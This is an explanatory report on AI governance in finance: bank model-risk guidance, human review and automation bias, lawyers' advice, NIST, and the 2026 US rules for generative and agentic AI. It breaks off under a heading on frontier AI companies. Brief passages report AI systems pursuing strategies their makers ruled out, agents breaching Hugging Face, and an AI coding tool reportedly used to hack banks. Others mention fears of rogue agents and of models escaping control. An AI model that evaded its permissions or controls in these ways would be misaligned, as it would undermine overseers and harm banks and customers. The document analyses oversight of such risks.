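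A case that did not involve AI shows how a regulator can hold an executive responsible for overseeing a technology supplier. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customer records to a new computer system and locked many customers out of their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that TSB supervised the supplier properly, including checking whether the supplier was ready for the move. The PRA did not expect him to have found the faults in the system himself.

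A learned model can fail even after everyone has taken the usual precautions. The manager then has a good defence and nobody is penalised, even though the customers suffered just as much. What counts as reasonable also depends partly on what other firms do, so if the whole industry uses models it barely understands, a manager can point out that everyone else did the same. Regulators could penalise managers for any serious failure, whatever steps they took, but few people would then accept responsibility for even a useful model.

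The regime probably works best for deciding whether to use a model at all. A director may never understand why a model refused a particular borrower, but can understand that nobody else in the bank does either, and can decide whether that is acceptable for mortgages. Prenio and Yong proposed a simple check of whether non-technical board members can understand the general concept of the model. This would catch a project that nobody can describe, but not the job applicant model, since any director can grasp the idea of learning from past CVs.

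British firms have found it easier to name an accountable person than to understand their models. The Bank of England and the FCA received 118 responses to their 2024 survey, and 84% of the firms had someone accountable for their approach to AI. Only 34% reported a complete understanding of the AI they used, while 46% reported a partial one, mainly because they used models from outside suppliers. Proudman had described this difficulty five years earlier.

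The same survey found that 75% of firms used AI and another 10% planned to within three years. In the 2019 survey, two thirds of firms used machine learning. Proudman's early results from that survey were higher, at 80%, with a median of six applications per firm, but they seem to have covered only firms that the Bank regulated. The 2019 and 2024 figures don't give a reliable rate of growth, because the samples differ and the later survey covered AI in general.

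### Does a human reviewer catch the errors?

Most of the principles also rely on people at a lower level. A *human in the loop* takes part in individual decisions, for instance by approving each loan refusal. A *human on the loop*, as Prenio and Yong use the term, is involved in design and later reviews. In the 2019 British survey, alerts and humans in the loop were the most common safeguards among firms that used machine learning.

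Supervisors had previously been more suspicious of human intervention in models. Under the Basel Committee's standards, a bank that uses its own credit models to calculate capital must record each case in which an employee overrules the model and track how it turns out. Prenio and Yong observed that for AI, supervisors treated human intervention more as a necessity. Prenio and Yong also saw some irony in relying on people to correct biases that models had mostly learned from people.

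In France, Dupont and colleagues explained why a reviewer might go along with a faulty model despite having doubts. An employee who overrules the model and turns out to be wrong may be held liable, whereas one who approves its mistake can blame the model, so agreeing is safer. Dupont and colleagues also advised against letting reviewers write the explanation of a model's output, because reviewers might supply a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the real one.

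Experiments suggest that people miss errors even when they have no such incentive. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a study of students who monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that alerted them to problems, and they knew the aid could be wrong but the gauges were fully reliable. When the aid failed to report a problem, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. When it recommended something the gauges showed to be wrong, they followed it about two thirds of the time. This tendency to defer to a machine is called *automation bias*.

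Credit officers have more time than students in a simulator and may know their customers, so they may not behave the same way. But in 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen found a related weakness in people recruited online to predict loan defaults with an algorithm's help. The participants were poor at judging the accuracy of both the algorithm's predictions and their own, and they did not rely on the algorithm more when it performed better.

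Even a reviewer who catches most of a model's errors may not reduce the number of wrong decisions. In an invented example, a model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 30 are wrong. The reviewer corrects 60% of the errors, or 18, but also overturns 2% of the 970 sound recommendations, or about 19. The bank ends up with about 31 wrong decisions, one more than without the review. If the reviewer overturned only 1% of the sound recommendations, the total would fall to about 22. A bank can only find out whether review helps by recording overrides and checking how they turned out, as the older Basel rules require.

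In one of the French workshops, a firm had partly replaced the staff who screened transactions for money laundering with an algorithm. People reviewed only the transactions it flagged, so the firm would gradually have lost the ability to measure how many the algorithm missed. The firm therefore kept some of these employees labelling transactions by hand alongside the algorithm, which also produced new training data. This is a better use of human judgement than asking someone to approve a long list of recommendations, because the employees reach their own conclusions.

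Firms will be reluctant to pay for much of this, since they often adopt AI to save labour. In the 2024 British survey, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous. These figures show that people were involved, but not whether they would have noticed a mistake.

### What generative AI added

Prenio and Yong updated their study in December 2024 with two colleagues. *Regulating AI in the financial sector* concludes that the risks of AI are largely ones supervisors already worry about, though AI can make some of them worse. Heavier use of data, for example, creates more opportunities for bias and breaches of privacy. The five common principles remained in place after ChatGPT's release. Newer guidance put more emphasis on privacy, safety and security, and added intellectual property and sustainability in response to interest in generative AI.

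The new risks in the review, hallucination and anthropomorphism, had had little chance to harm customers because banks and insurers were using generative AI mostly to make their own staff more productive, with relatively few uses in customer service or high-risk activities. They were worried about customers' reactions, dependence on a few suppliers and uncertain regulation. This caution may not last. The review cites a forecast that banks' annual spending on generative AI will rise from $3.86 billion in 2023 to almost $85 billion in 2030.

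The review suggests that firms' governance rules might need to specify what role people play in preventing harm. Both new risks make that role harder. People who treat a program like a person may trust it more than they would a score, and a false statement in fluent prose is harder to spot than an absurd number. A compliance officer given a model's summary of a 200-page contract has to read the contract to be sure the model has not invented a clause, so the summary saves very little time.

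## What lawyers told financial firms

A firm could ignore the supervisors' principles without necessarily breaking any law. The lawyers who advised banks, insurers and fund managers had a narrower question to answer: what a model's mistakes could cost the client. They published some of their answers in longer reports and in *client notes*, short articles written to inform existing clients and attract new ones.

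### What executives told Baker McKenzie

The international law firm Baker McKenzie commissioned two reports from the publisher Euromoney, which surveyed executives at financial firms and interviewed experts, including some of the law firm's partners. *Ghosts in the Machine* (2016) draws on a survey of 424 executives, and *Ghosts in the Machine Revisited* (2018) draws on a survey of 355.

In 2016, 47% of the executives were not confident that their organisation properly understood the legal risks of new financial technology. In 2018 the figure was 53%, though the two groups of respondents differed, so the rise may mean little. Only 12% of the 2018 respondents put identifying and mitigating legal risks among their three toughest obstacles to introducing AI, compared with 50% for its cost and 7% for ethical concerns. Among firms already using AI, 22% said it raised ethical concerns they were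 not addressing.

The reports turned this vague unease into questions about who pays for losses. The 2016 report pointed out that if a fund loses money because a model misread bad data, it is unclear whether the fund, the people who wrote the algorithm, the exchange or the data supplier is liable. Two years later Sue McLean, a Baker McKenzie partner, said firms might have to revise their standard contracts before hiring an AI supplier. A lender could, for example, make the supplier pay for losses caused by a coding error but accept losses from using the model on the wrong kind of borrower. This is close to the distinction in SR 11-7 between error and misuse. But a contract only allocates losses between the two companies, and the lender still has its legal duties to the borrower.

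Another partner, Arun Srivastava, saw liability as a reason to adopt AI. Banks had paid billions of dollars in fines for their traders' misconduct, so he considered it logical for them to automate as many decisions as they could. He warned that this might reduce misconduct, but the unknown risks of AI would remain.

The executives were surprisingly open to regulation. In 2016, 60% thought existing regulation was insufficient for AI, and in 2018, 59% did. (The second report calls this a 10% decrease, which doesn't match the first report's figure.) In 2016, 56% also said that letting regulators examine trading algorithms would help keep the financial system safe. The CFTC was then trying to get access to trading firms' source code, and the report raised the same concerns as the industry about theft and intellectual property. Many of the respondents worked for banks and insurers, which had less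 trading code to protect than trading firms did.

### How a speech became advice

On 14 November 2018, the day after Lael Brainard of the Federal Reserve gave her speech on AI in finance, Eamonn Moran published a note on it, *AI's Role In Financial Services* (Moran, 2018). Moran was a lawyer at Kilpatrick Townsend who had previously worked on regulations at the CFPB. He told compliance staff to look to fair lending law, the duty to give reasons for refusing credit, and the Federal Reserve's guidance on vendors and on model risk (SR 11-7). He warned that some AI tools were so opaque that lenders could find it hard to produce those reasons. The CFPB did not issue its strict circular on the subject until May 2022.

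Moran's note also made the speech sound firmer than it was. He wrote that "the regulators have concluded" that certain laws and guidance appeared particularly relevant and well suited to AI. Brainard was speaking for herself and had said only that they appeared particularly relevant. Moran left out her point that banks could use opaque models with extra controls.

This is sensible caution for a bank's lawyer, since preparing takes only time and money, and a client that waits may face criticism if examiners later apply SR 11-7 to AI. But a remark by one official can look much like a rule by the time it reaches a bank's compliance department. Such advice helps explain why non-binding guidance still changes what firms do.

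### Andrew Burt and SR 11-7

Brainard's speech also suggests some influence in the other direction, from a lawyer to an official. In January 2018 Andrew Burt, a lawyer at the data software company Immuta, argued for building on existing oversight in a *New York Times* article headed "Leave A.I. Alone". Brainard cited the article that November, in the same footnote as SR 11-7.

Burt probably gave Brainard a convenient reference for a view that officials already held. Her citation documents a borrowing, but it doesn't show that he changed the Federal Reserve's position. The guidance was the Federal Reserve's own and was seven years old. Brainard also quoted a White House science council's report for the idea of starting with existing rules, and that report came out in October 2016, more than a year before Burt's article.

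In June 2018 Immuta and the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit organisation, published *Beyond Explainability*, a guide for companies that use machine learning. The Future of Privacy Forum (2018) announced it as the "first-ever" framework of its kind for practitioners, but Burt, Shirrell and colleagues (2018) wrote in the guide that their recommendations drew on lessons from applying other frameworks, including SR 11-7 and the European Central Bank's guide to reviewing banks' internal models.

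Burt and colleagues borrowed the term "effective challenge" from SR 11-7 and quoted its passage on independent validation. They also told companies to keep an inventory of their models and to divide the work among three "lines of defense". Data owners and data scientists build the model in the first line, other data scientists and legal staff review it in the second, and the third carries out periodic audits. They said that frameworks like SR 11-7 had inspired these lines, and that auditors commonly used the same scheme.

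The paper applies to any company, so it adapts rules written for banks, and its main addition is a role for lawyers. At the start of a project, legal staff describe the outcomes that could get the company sued, and data scientists then test for them. If the lawyers worry about sex discrimination, for instance, the testers can change an applicant's sex in the data and see whether the output changes, then look for other variables that stand in for sex. Third-line reviews take place at least every six months, and the reviewers' checklist includes whether they have enough authority to withdraw a model.

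The paper is weaker in two respects than the guidance it borrowed from. Burt and colleagues wanted second-line reviewers to work in the first line on other projects, so that expertise would spread. This makes reviewers better informed, but a data scientist who criticises a colleague's model may later have their own model reviewed by that colleague. Under SR 11-7, validators should have the right incentives as well as the right skills. Burt and colleagues also advised senior review boards to design and audit the process instead of approving each model, since individual approval could slow production. This is practical for a company with hundreds of film recommendation models, but less reassuring for a lender.

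Bank examiners also checked banks against SR 11-7 and could ask whether anyone had ever forced a change to a model. Most companies that might use *Beyond Explainability* had no such examiner, so they needed another reason to follow it, and Burt pointed to the risk of being sued.

### A law firm for models

Burt and Patrick Hall, a data scientist at the software company H2O.ai, launched the law firm bnh.ai in Washington in March 2020. They chose the city because it allowed non-lawyers to co-own law firms. In BigDATAwire's *New Law Firm Tackles AI Liability* (2020), Burt grouped the liabilities of AI under fairness, privacy and security. A mistake could expose a client to a regulator's fine, a lawsuit or a damaged reputation. He expected class actions, in which a group sues together, because one faulty model can affect many people at once. He considered AI technology largely ready for use and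 called liability the biggest barrier to its adoption.

The claim suited his business, because companies that believed it had reason to buy both legal advice and software. Immuta, which was incubating the new law firm, sold software for controlling how companies use data.

The firm later changed its name to Luminos.Law, and Brenda Leong, who co-wrote *Beyond Explainability*, became a partner. Its services included model risk management frameworks, according to IAPP's *Brenda Leong, AIGP, CIPP/US*. Burt had in effect helped turn a bank supervisor's guidance into a product for companies outside bank supervision.

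### The route to NIST

Burt and Hall also brought SR 11-7 into the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that writes voluntary technical standards. They wrote NIST's March 2022 guidance on bias in AI with four other people, and its cover gives their affiliation as BNH.AI. *Beyond Explainability*'s other three authors are not listed.

*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022) cited SR 11-7 several times in its governance chapter. It called effective challenge a central part of model risk management, which the financial sector relied on heavily to reduce the risks of algorithms. It recommended the three lines of defense, citing Canada's banking supervisor, but conceded that smaller organisations might find them impractical. It noted that large consumer finance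 companies by then commonly had a chief model risk officer, and recommended similarly making a specific team or person responsible for bias.

The NIST guidance took the idea of effective challenge from SR 11-7 by two documented routes. It cites SR 11-7, and Burt worked on both the guidance and *Beyond Explainability*. In SR 11-7, effective challenge protects a bank from relying on a bad model. In the NIST guidance, it also protects the people a model is used to make decisions about, whether or not the company loses anything.

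The guidance on bias belongs to a series that NIST produced around its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for all industries that followed in January 2023. NIST (2022) also lists Hall as moderator of a panel on how organisations should govern AI risk, at a workshop on the framework. The panel's speakers included Agus Sudjianto of the bank Wells Fargo. Jack Clark of Anthropic, a frontier AI company, spoke on the measurement panel the day before. People from banking and frontier AI contributed to the same workshop, but this doesn't prove that either group took ideas from the other.

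On the day NIST published the framework, Burt predicted that it would set the *standard of care*, the level of caution a court expects of a reasonable company. He explained in BigDATAwire's *NIST Puts AI Risk Management on the Map with New Framework* (2023) that people suing a company could ask why it had not followed the framework. The voluntary framework could therefore gain some legal force without any new law.

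The prediction was plausible, but Burt had a stake in it. His firm audited AI systems, and he expected the framework to become the standard way to audit them. He had also co-written NIST's guidance on bias ten months earlier, which the article did not mention. That guidance carries a notice that it does not establish any legal standard. A court can still consider voluntary guidance, but whether a company was negligent depends on the whole case.

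### Which dangers lawyers named

The table compares the two Baker McKenzie reports, Moran's note, *Beyond Explainability* and Burt's remarks at the launch of bnh.ai. A dash means the danger does not appear in that source.

| Danger | 2016 survey report | 2018 survey report | Note on the 2018 speech | *Beyond Explainability* | Launch of bnh.ai, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination claims | – | Biased data could cost someone a mortgage | Fair lending law | Variables that stand in for race or sex | Unfairness as a liability |
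| Unexplained decisions | Traders may not understand their own models | Opaque models may harm the wider system | Reasons for refusing credit | Accuracy gained at the expense of explanation | Firms lack insight into models in use |
| Data protection | More personal data to lose | Privacy law limits the use of data | – | Record where personal data is used | Privacy as a liability |
| Supplier contracts | Unclear who bears a loss | Standard contracts may need revision | Guidance on vendors applies | – | – |
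| Market abuse | A survey question | A survey question | – | – | – |
| Records demanded in court | Only regulators' access to code | – | – | Test records as proof of effort | – |

Five public documents cannot show how often lawyers gave each warning, especially as most legal advice is confidential. The documents also differ in scope, as the Baker McKenzie reports cover the whole financial industry, while Moran was summarising a bank supervisor's speech, which probably explains why he didn't discuss market abuse.

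Law firms later paid more attention to trading. Sidley's *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Markets* (2024) covers systemic risk and new forms of market manipulation by models that learn through trial and error. Sidley found no clear evidence that such techniques were common in trading systems yet, but regulators had begun to warn about them.

### Records that help and records that hurt

The last row of the table is the most surprising, because none of the five documents warns that the other side in a lawsuit might use a company's testing records. Burt and colleagues wanted companies to document all their testing, partly to prove that they had tried to avoid harm.

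Suppose a lender tests its model in March and finds that it approves far fewer women than men. If the lender changes the model in April, the test record helps to show that it took care. If it is still using the old model in December, a rejected applicant's lawyer can ask for the record and argue that the lender knew about the problem for nine months. A lender that never ran the test would have no record to hand over, but it might have to explain why it didn't test the model.

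Lawyers can offer clients a way around this dilemma. In the United States, *privilege* generally keeps confidential communications between lawyers and clients about legal advice out of court. A company that tests its model at its lawyers' request may be able to withhold the lawyers' assessment from an opponent, but not the underlying facts. The law firm ZwillGen took on Luminos.Law's lawyers and data scientists in January 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *ZwillGen Adds Artificial Intelligence Expertise From Luminos.Law* (2025). That July, ZwillGen began offering "automated and privileged assessments" of AI, including tests for bias (ZwillGen 2025).

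Legal privilege can encourage a nervous company to test its models, which is better than deliberate ignorance. But it also keeps the results from other people who could learn from them. The Upstart monitor's four public reports let outsiders follow a dispute about fairness and accuracy in detail, while the same findings in a privileged assessment could have helped only one company.

### How far to trust the advice

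The lawyers raised some issues early. The 2016 report covered the question of who would pay for a model's mistakes three years before James Proudman of the Bank of England raised the problem of who is at fault when a supplier's model goes wrong. *Beyond Explainability* recommended that companies look for proxies for sex and race more than a year before the Apple Card complaints. The lawyers often passed on concerns from regulators and researchers, but in terms that a finance director would take seriously.

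They also had reasons to prefer existing law and plenty of documentation. A lawyer who already knows SR 11-7 can sell that knowledge immediately, and every new record gives lawyers something to draft or review. But new laws also bring lawyers work, so self-interest could also lead them to favor new regulation. In the 2016 survey, respondents in legal, compliance and regulatory jobs were among those calling most strongly for it. They worked inside firms and had to decide what vague rules meant, so clearer rules would have made their jobs easier.

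The stronger reason for caution is that liability depends on the law as well as the harm. When the CFPB removed disparate impact from its credit rules in April 2026, a bank that had tested its models only because its lawyers feared a claim had less reason to continue, even though the models were no fairer than before.

### Harms with no claimant

Law firms' notes to clients are likely to mention a harm if someone could trace it to the client and make the client pay. The Financial Stability Board's concern that many firms would rely on the same model does not fit this description well. If ten lenders use one model and all fail together, each may have chosen a respected supplier and tested the product carefully. The standard of care can make this danger worse, because a firm judged partly by what others do is safer in court if it buys what they buy.

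Respondents to the 2018 survey chose the biggest danger to the whole financial system from a list of five. Their answers were spread fairly evenly, from 24% for the widespread use of opaque models to 14% for misplaced trust in AI. Two of the options repeat phrases from the FSB's 2017 report almost word for word, so the law firm had picked up the supervisors' concern. But the lawyers quoted in the survey report gave no advice about it, and it is hard to see what they could have told a single client to do.

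The lawyers' advice also leaves out misuse by outsiders, for a similar reason. A bank may have to compensate a customer who is tricked, but it isn't responsible for whoever built or published the criminal's tools. Moran covered most of Brainard's points but left out her warning about AI-written phishing emails.

Liability is also a poor guide to very large harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. A firm worth $2 billion loses little more by causing $50 billion of damage than by causing $2 billion, so advice based on the firm's own losses will undervalue any precaution against the larger disaster.

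Both Baker McKenzie reports mention models that escape their makers' control, but neither treats this as a legal risk. The 2016 report quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of highly advanced AI. He put the chance of programming sufficient safeguards into such AI at 5%. The quotation appears in a passage about firms that rush trading programs to market.

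The 2018 report gives a more concrete example from Sentient Technologies, which ran a hedge fund and had planned to let AI make all its stock trades. Its chief investment officer, Jeff Holman, said the company might rule out a strategy such as market timing, but the AI would occasionally find a way to pursue it anyway. Sentient therefore had human portfolio managers check the AI's strategies. The report presents this as a lesson in running a fund, and no lawyer comments on it.

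## US bank regulators and generative AI in 2026

SR 11-7 was in effect for fifteen years, and in that time lawyers applied its ideas well beyond banking. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced it with SR 26-2, which covers credit models built with machine learning but excludes generative AI and *agentic AI*. Agentic AI systems can take actions themselves, such as sending a payment. Regulators, state officials and commentators disagreed for much of the rest of the year about what should apply to the excluded systems.

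### What changed from SR 11-7

The new text resembles the old one in outline but asks less of banks on most points.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates | Only a "complex" one; simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no theory behind them don't count |
| Which banks | No size threshold in the original text | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets |
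| How often to review | Every model at least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Who checks | People with the right incentives, skill and influence | People with the expertise, independence and standing to force changes |
| Evidence of sound design | Theory and logic that research and industry practice generally support | Theory for some models, interpretability measures or comparison with other models for others |
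| If a bank falls short | Not legally binding, but examiners used it | No supervisory criticism for that alone |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Left out |

The agencies did not say how complex a method must be to count as a model. A credit model learned from data clearly still counts. A hand-built expert score probably met the 2011 definition but probably doesn't meet the new one.

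The Federal Reserve and OCC also narrowed the harm covered by model risk to "adverse financial consequences". The 2011 text had included damage to a bank's reputation. Read literally, the new definition means that a model that treats customers unfairly without financial harm to the bank carries no model risk, though the bank must still obey fair lending law.

A bank now decides how closely to examine a model mostly by its *materiality*, which depends on how much business relies on the model and what the bank uses it for. A simple formula that sets reserves for a $10 billion mortgage portfolio would therefore get more attention than a complex one that picks which web page to show. If a model is immaterial, the bank may only need to list it, monitor its performance and watch for signs that it is becoming material.

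The agencies kept effective challenge, the critical review at the centre of SR 11-7, almost unchanged. But they now say that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk department. They also let a bank with an urgent business need use a model before validating it, if the bank takes extra care, such as limiting the model's use. Both changes are reasonable for a well-run bank, but a badly run one can claim urgent need too often.

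The line about supervisory criticism builds on existing policy, since its footnote cites the 2021 rules in which the agencies confirmed that guidance is not binding. Examiners can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. But in August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC adopted standards meant to focus examiners on material financial risks instead of process and documentation, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*. Much of model risk management consists of process and documentation, so examiners could easily dismiss a missing validation report as paperwork until the model fails.

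### Leaving generative AI out

The agencies explained in a footnote that the guidance does not cover generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". They said each bank should rely on its own risk management to decide what controls these systems need.

SR 11-7 didn't cover all of generative AI either. A chatbot's reply to a customer isn't a quantitative estimate, so it arguably fell outside the old definition of a model. SR 26-2's exclusion of generative AI matters more when a generative model produces a number. Suppose one bank scores loan applications with a decision-tree model, and another has a language model read each file and estimate the applicant's chance of default. Both numbers serve the same purpose, and the language model's is harder to check, but SR 26-2 covers only the decision-tree model.

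The OCC's April bulletin to bank chief executives, *Model Risk Management* (2026), withdrew the agency's 2021 booklet for examiners, which had covered AI. It also said that the three regulators planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. It is unclear whether they have done so.

Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, noted regulators' signals that the technology was changing too fast for definitive guidance, but argued that banks still had to address its risks. This is legally correct, since banks must operate safely with or without guidance. In practice they may not do so, because a risk manager who wants money for testing has a weaker case without guidance to cite.

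Another opinion piece, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, proposed testing whether a bank could name, without first making a phone call, the one person accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes. It also argued that every department that governs a bank's conduct, from procurement to internal audit, would have to update its assumptions for machines that act without being asked.

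### A framework for examiners

The OCC returned to the subject on 4 November with a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), containing a framework to help its examiners assess banks' use of AI. The title is misleading because the OCC applies "super intelligence" to everything that US law had called artificial intelligence, along with its "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", and not only to the kind of AI that Bostrom wrote about. The framework's main example even includes a simple agent that follows fixed rules. The OCC took the term from an executive order published on 2 October. It disclosed that it had prepared the document with the help of AI and that a person had reviewed, edited and approved it.

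The OCC's framework is mainly for generative and agentic AI, because SR 26-2 already covers the rest. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), it is written for examiners, and banks are not expected to assess themselves against it. But Schroeder (2026), in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners*, observed that banks typically follow such guidance closely. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained the details to clients in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), nine days after the OCC issued the framework. Lawyers had similarly turned Brainard's 2018 speech into advice.

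The OCC grouped sixteen components under six pillars. Suppose a bank wants an agent to refund card fees to customers who complain:

- *Purpose* concerns what the agent may do. The bank might record that it can issue refunds but not change a customer's address, which systems it can reach, and when a person must step in.
- *Risk* concerns what happens if the agent gets something wrong. The bank might assess this before launch and again after any material change.
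- *Control* covers ways to prevent harmful actions, including human approval, cybersecurity and limits on the data the agent can see.
- *Oversight* settles who watches the agent and which executive answers for it.
- *Resilience* concerns how the bank would notice a failure, suspend the agent and keep paying refunds without it.
- *Assurance* is evidence that the controls still work, from testing, records, checks on suppliers and internal audit.

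Much of the framework comes from model risk management. The OCC documents this link by citing its April bulletin and describing the framework as a supplement to existing practice. The limits on what an agent may do are closer to the European rules for trading programs, but there is no documented borrowing from those rules.

Under resilience, the OCC includes outside agents that reach the bank through its own channels, such as a customer's AI assistant logging in to move money. The bank did not build or buy that agent and can't validate it. SR 11-7 has no counterpart to this risk, which more closely resembles Brainard's 2018 warning about AI-written phishing.

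The OCC also accepted that some checks work differently on generative models. These models are often *non-deterministic*, meaning the same request can produce different answers, and the supplier may update them at any time. Suppose the refund agent makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 cases. A validator who tries 500 cases has about a 61% chance of seeing no mistake (0.999^500). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, the validator would need about 3,000 cases without a mistake, and would arguably have to start again after each update. Morrison Foerster reported that monitoring may therefore cover not only average performance but also rare events that could cause material harm.

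### Ranking a drafting assistant and a payment agent

The OCC suggests that banks apply stronger controls to AI uses with worse potential consequences. A bank may classify each use by those consequences, by *transfer of agency* (how far the bank lets the system act on its own) and by the degree of human oversight. The system's technical sophistication is not supposed to decide the classification. The bank may also consider whether it can reverse a decision, how sensitive the data are and how broad the system's permissions are.

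The OCC gives the example of a simple agent that can initiate transactions, which it says could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write. By that reasoning, a hypothetical bank's refund agent, which follows a few dozen fixed rules but can initiate transactions, could be riskier than the powerful language model that summarises loan files for its loan officers.

| | Drafting assistant | Refund agent |
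|---|---|---|
| What could go wrong | An officer relies on a wrong summary | Money goes to the wrong people |
| Can the bank undo it? | Usually, by rereading the file before deciding | Perhaps not, once the money has gone |
| Transfer of agency | None on paper, because it only writes | High, because it sends payments |
| Human oversight | An officer reads every summary | A person approves only large refunds |

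The refund agent belongs in the higher tier, although it is by far the simpler of the two. The classification affects how the bank uses its staff. The bank can have a human in the loop approve each payment or rely on a human *on* the loop, the OCC's term for someone who watches the agent and can intervene. This oversight is a stronger safeguard than the later reviews Prenio and Yong had in mind.

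If the agent handles 1,000 refunds a day and a person spends one minute on each, approving them all would take almost 17 hours a day, which is full-time work for two people. The bank might require approval only for refunds above $500. If these make up 3% of the total, approving them would take half an hour a day. A person can watch the others go through, but a mistake that affects every customer could send out hundreds of payments before anyone reacts. An automatic cap on total refunds, say $100,000 a day, is the kind of control Knight Capital lacked, and it would limit the damage without any human judgement.

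The drafting assistant's low risk tier may stop being accurate if officers come to trust the summaries and no longer open the files. The assistant would then in effect help decide who gets a loan, though nobody had given it a new permission. If it invented a missed payment, the bank might refuse the applicant and send a false reason. The OCC envisages a new assessment after a material change, but a bank could easily miss a habit that grows over several months. The bank could have officers decide a sample of cases from the files alone and compare the results.

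Setting technical sophistication aside is also a problem, because an agent's permissions limit the damage it can do only if it stays within them, and a more capable model may be better at getting around them. The OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face show that this can happen. A powerful model that only drafts text is safer than a simple payment agent if the bank has effectively confined it to drafting, but perhaps not if it can also run code on the bank's network. The OCC partly covers this, because it counts the breadth of an agent's permissions and tools as part of what an attacker could exploit. A bank could easily add the model's hacking ability to its own list of factors.

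### Are the existing categories enough?

The OCC told examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. In its view, AI can worsen any of the existing types of bank risk, such as credit risk, compliance risk and operational risk, which includes system failures. This view is close to Brainard's case for existing rules.

The argument has practical advantages, since a bank that set up a separate AI risk department might take work away from the people who understand loans or payments and spend months arguing about whether a spreadsheet add-in counts as AI. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026), Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, took a similar view of the tools. He argued that federal guidance had stopped short of rules for AI but that examiners already had some means of making sure these systems operate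 safely.

In September, the state regulators' umbrella group published a guide with questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners to use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, including many far below the $30 billion at which SR 26-2 becomes most relevant. The guide came out seven weeks before the OCC's framework, which the OCC described as the first of its kind. Both sort uses of AI into tiers, but there is no evidence that the OCC took the idea from the states.

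The state guide doesn't necessarily contradict the OCC. An examiner can ask special questions about AI and still record the answers under operational or credit risk. Attorneys general objected more sharply, writing to Congress later in September to warn that AI threatened the financial system. Federal banking agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, and the attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite, according to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Only a law could achieve what they wanted, since the agencies had made clear that their own documents were not binding.

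### Hackers, rogue agents and shared suppliers

Supervisors seem to have been more worried than their guidance suggests. In May, the OCC warned in its half-yearly risk report that AI was "significantly transforming" cyber threats to banks because it helps fraudsters and lets less skilled criminals mount attacks, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

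In October, Reuters reported that three top US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were privately questioning banks about advanced AI (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*). They asked whether banks used Chinese technology, whether they used AI agents for cyber defence and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from an attack. The report relied on six people familiar with the matter, some of whom feared that cyberattacks or rogue agents could undermine global financial stability.

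These fears had some basis. The security company CrowdStrike believed someone in China had probably used a Chinese AI agent and Anthropic's Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. An anonymous executive at a large European bank feared major damage to banks and markets within six months, though one person's forecast is weak evidence of what will happen. The regulators' questions do show which issues they thought were worth raising.

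A defender of the existing categories could fairly reply that a hacked bank suffers an operational loss, and relies on the same backups, spare systems and crisis plans, whether or not the hacker used AI. AI may change how many attacks arrive at once and how fast they develop, but a bank can respond by testing its recovery plans against harsher assumptions, without adding a new heading to its risk report.

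The categories work less well when one AI model serves many parts of a bank. Suppose a bank uses one model to summarise loan files, answer complaints and screen payments, and a supplier's update makes the model slightly worse. The lending, customer service and compliance departments each lose $2 million, but the bank tells its board only about losses above $3 million. No department reports its loss, although the model has cost the bank $6 million. The OCC said that it did not mean to require banks to add up their AI risk. It did suggest tracing how AI problems spread between categories, and internal reports may cover *concentrations*, or heavy reliance on one model or supplier. Banks don't have to do either, but one that does both would probably notice the pattern.

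The same agencies are also revising their guidance on suppliers, together with the credit union regulator. Their September proposal would replace 2023 guidance they now consider too detailed, but banks would remain liable for what suppliers do on their behalf in regulated banking, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The comment period ended on 16 November. A liable bank has a reason to choose its supplier carefully, but it may not know how many competitors have chosen the same one.

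The Financial Stability Board has always looked at whether many institutions depend on the same model, which is the main difference between its work and the OCC's framework. In June 2026 the FSB consulted on sound practices for AI, which will be no more binding than the American documents. But it had already proposed that national authorities count how many institutions use each popular model. An OCC examiner who follows the framework perfectly at one bank will learn whether its refund agent has a spending cap, but someone at the OCC would have to combine the examiners' answers to find out whether fifty other banks run their agents on the same model.

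## Risk governance inside frontier AI companies

US examiners can ask a bank how it controls an agent built on another company's model, but the model's developer has mostly written its own rules. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish *safety frameworks*, in which each company lists the dangers it tests for and the safeguards it will add if a model turns out to be dangerous. Other texts advise these companies on how to divide the work of managing risk, and some borrow openly from banking.

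### Bank guidance in NIST's Playbook

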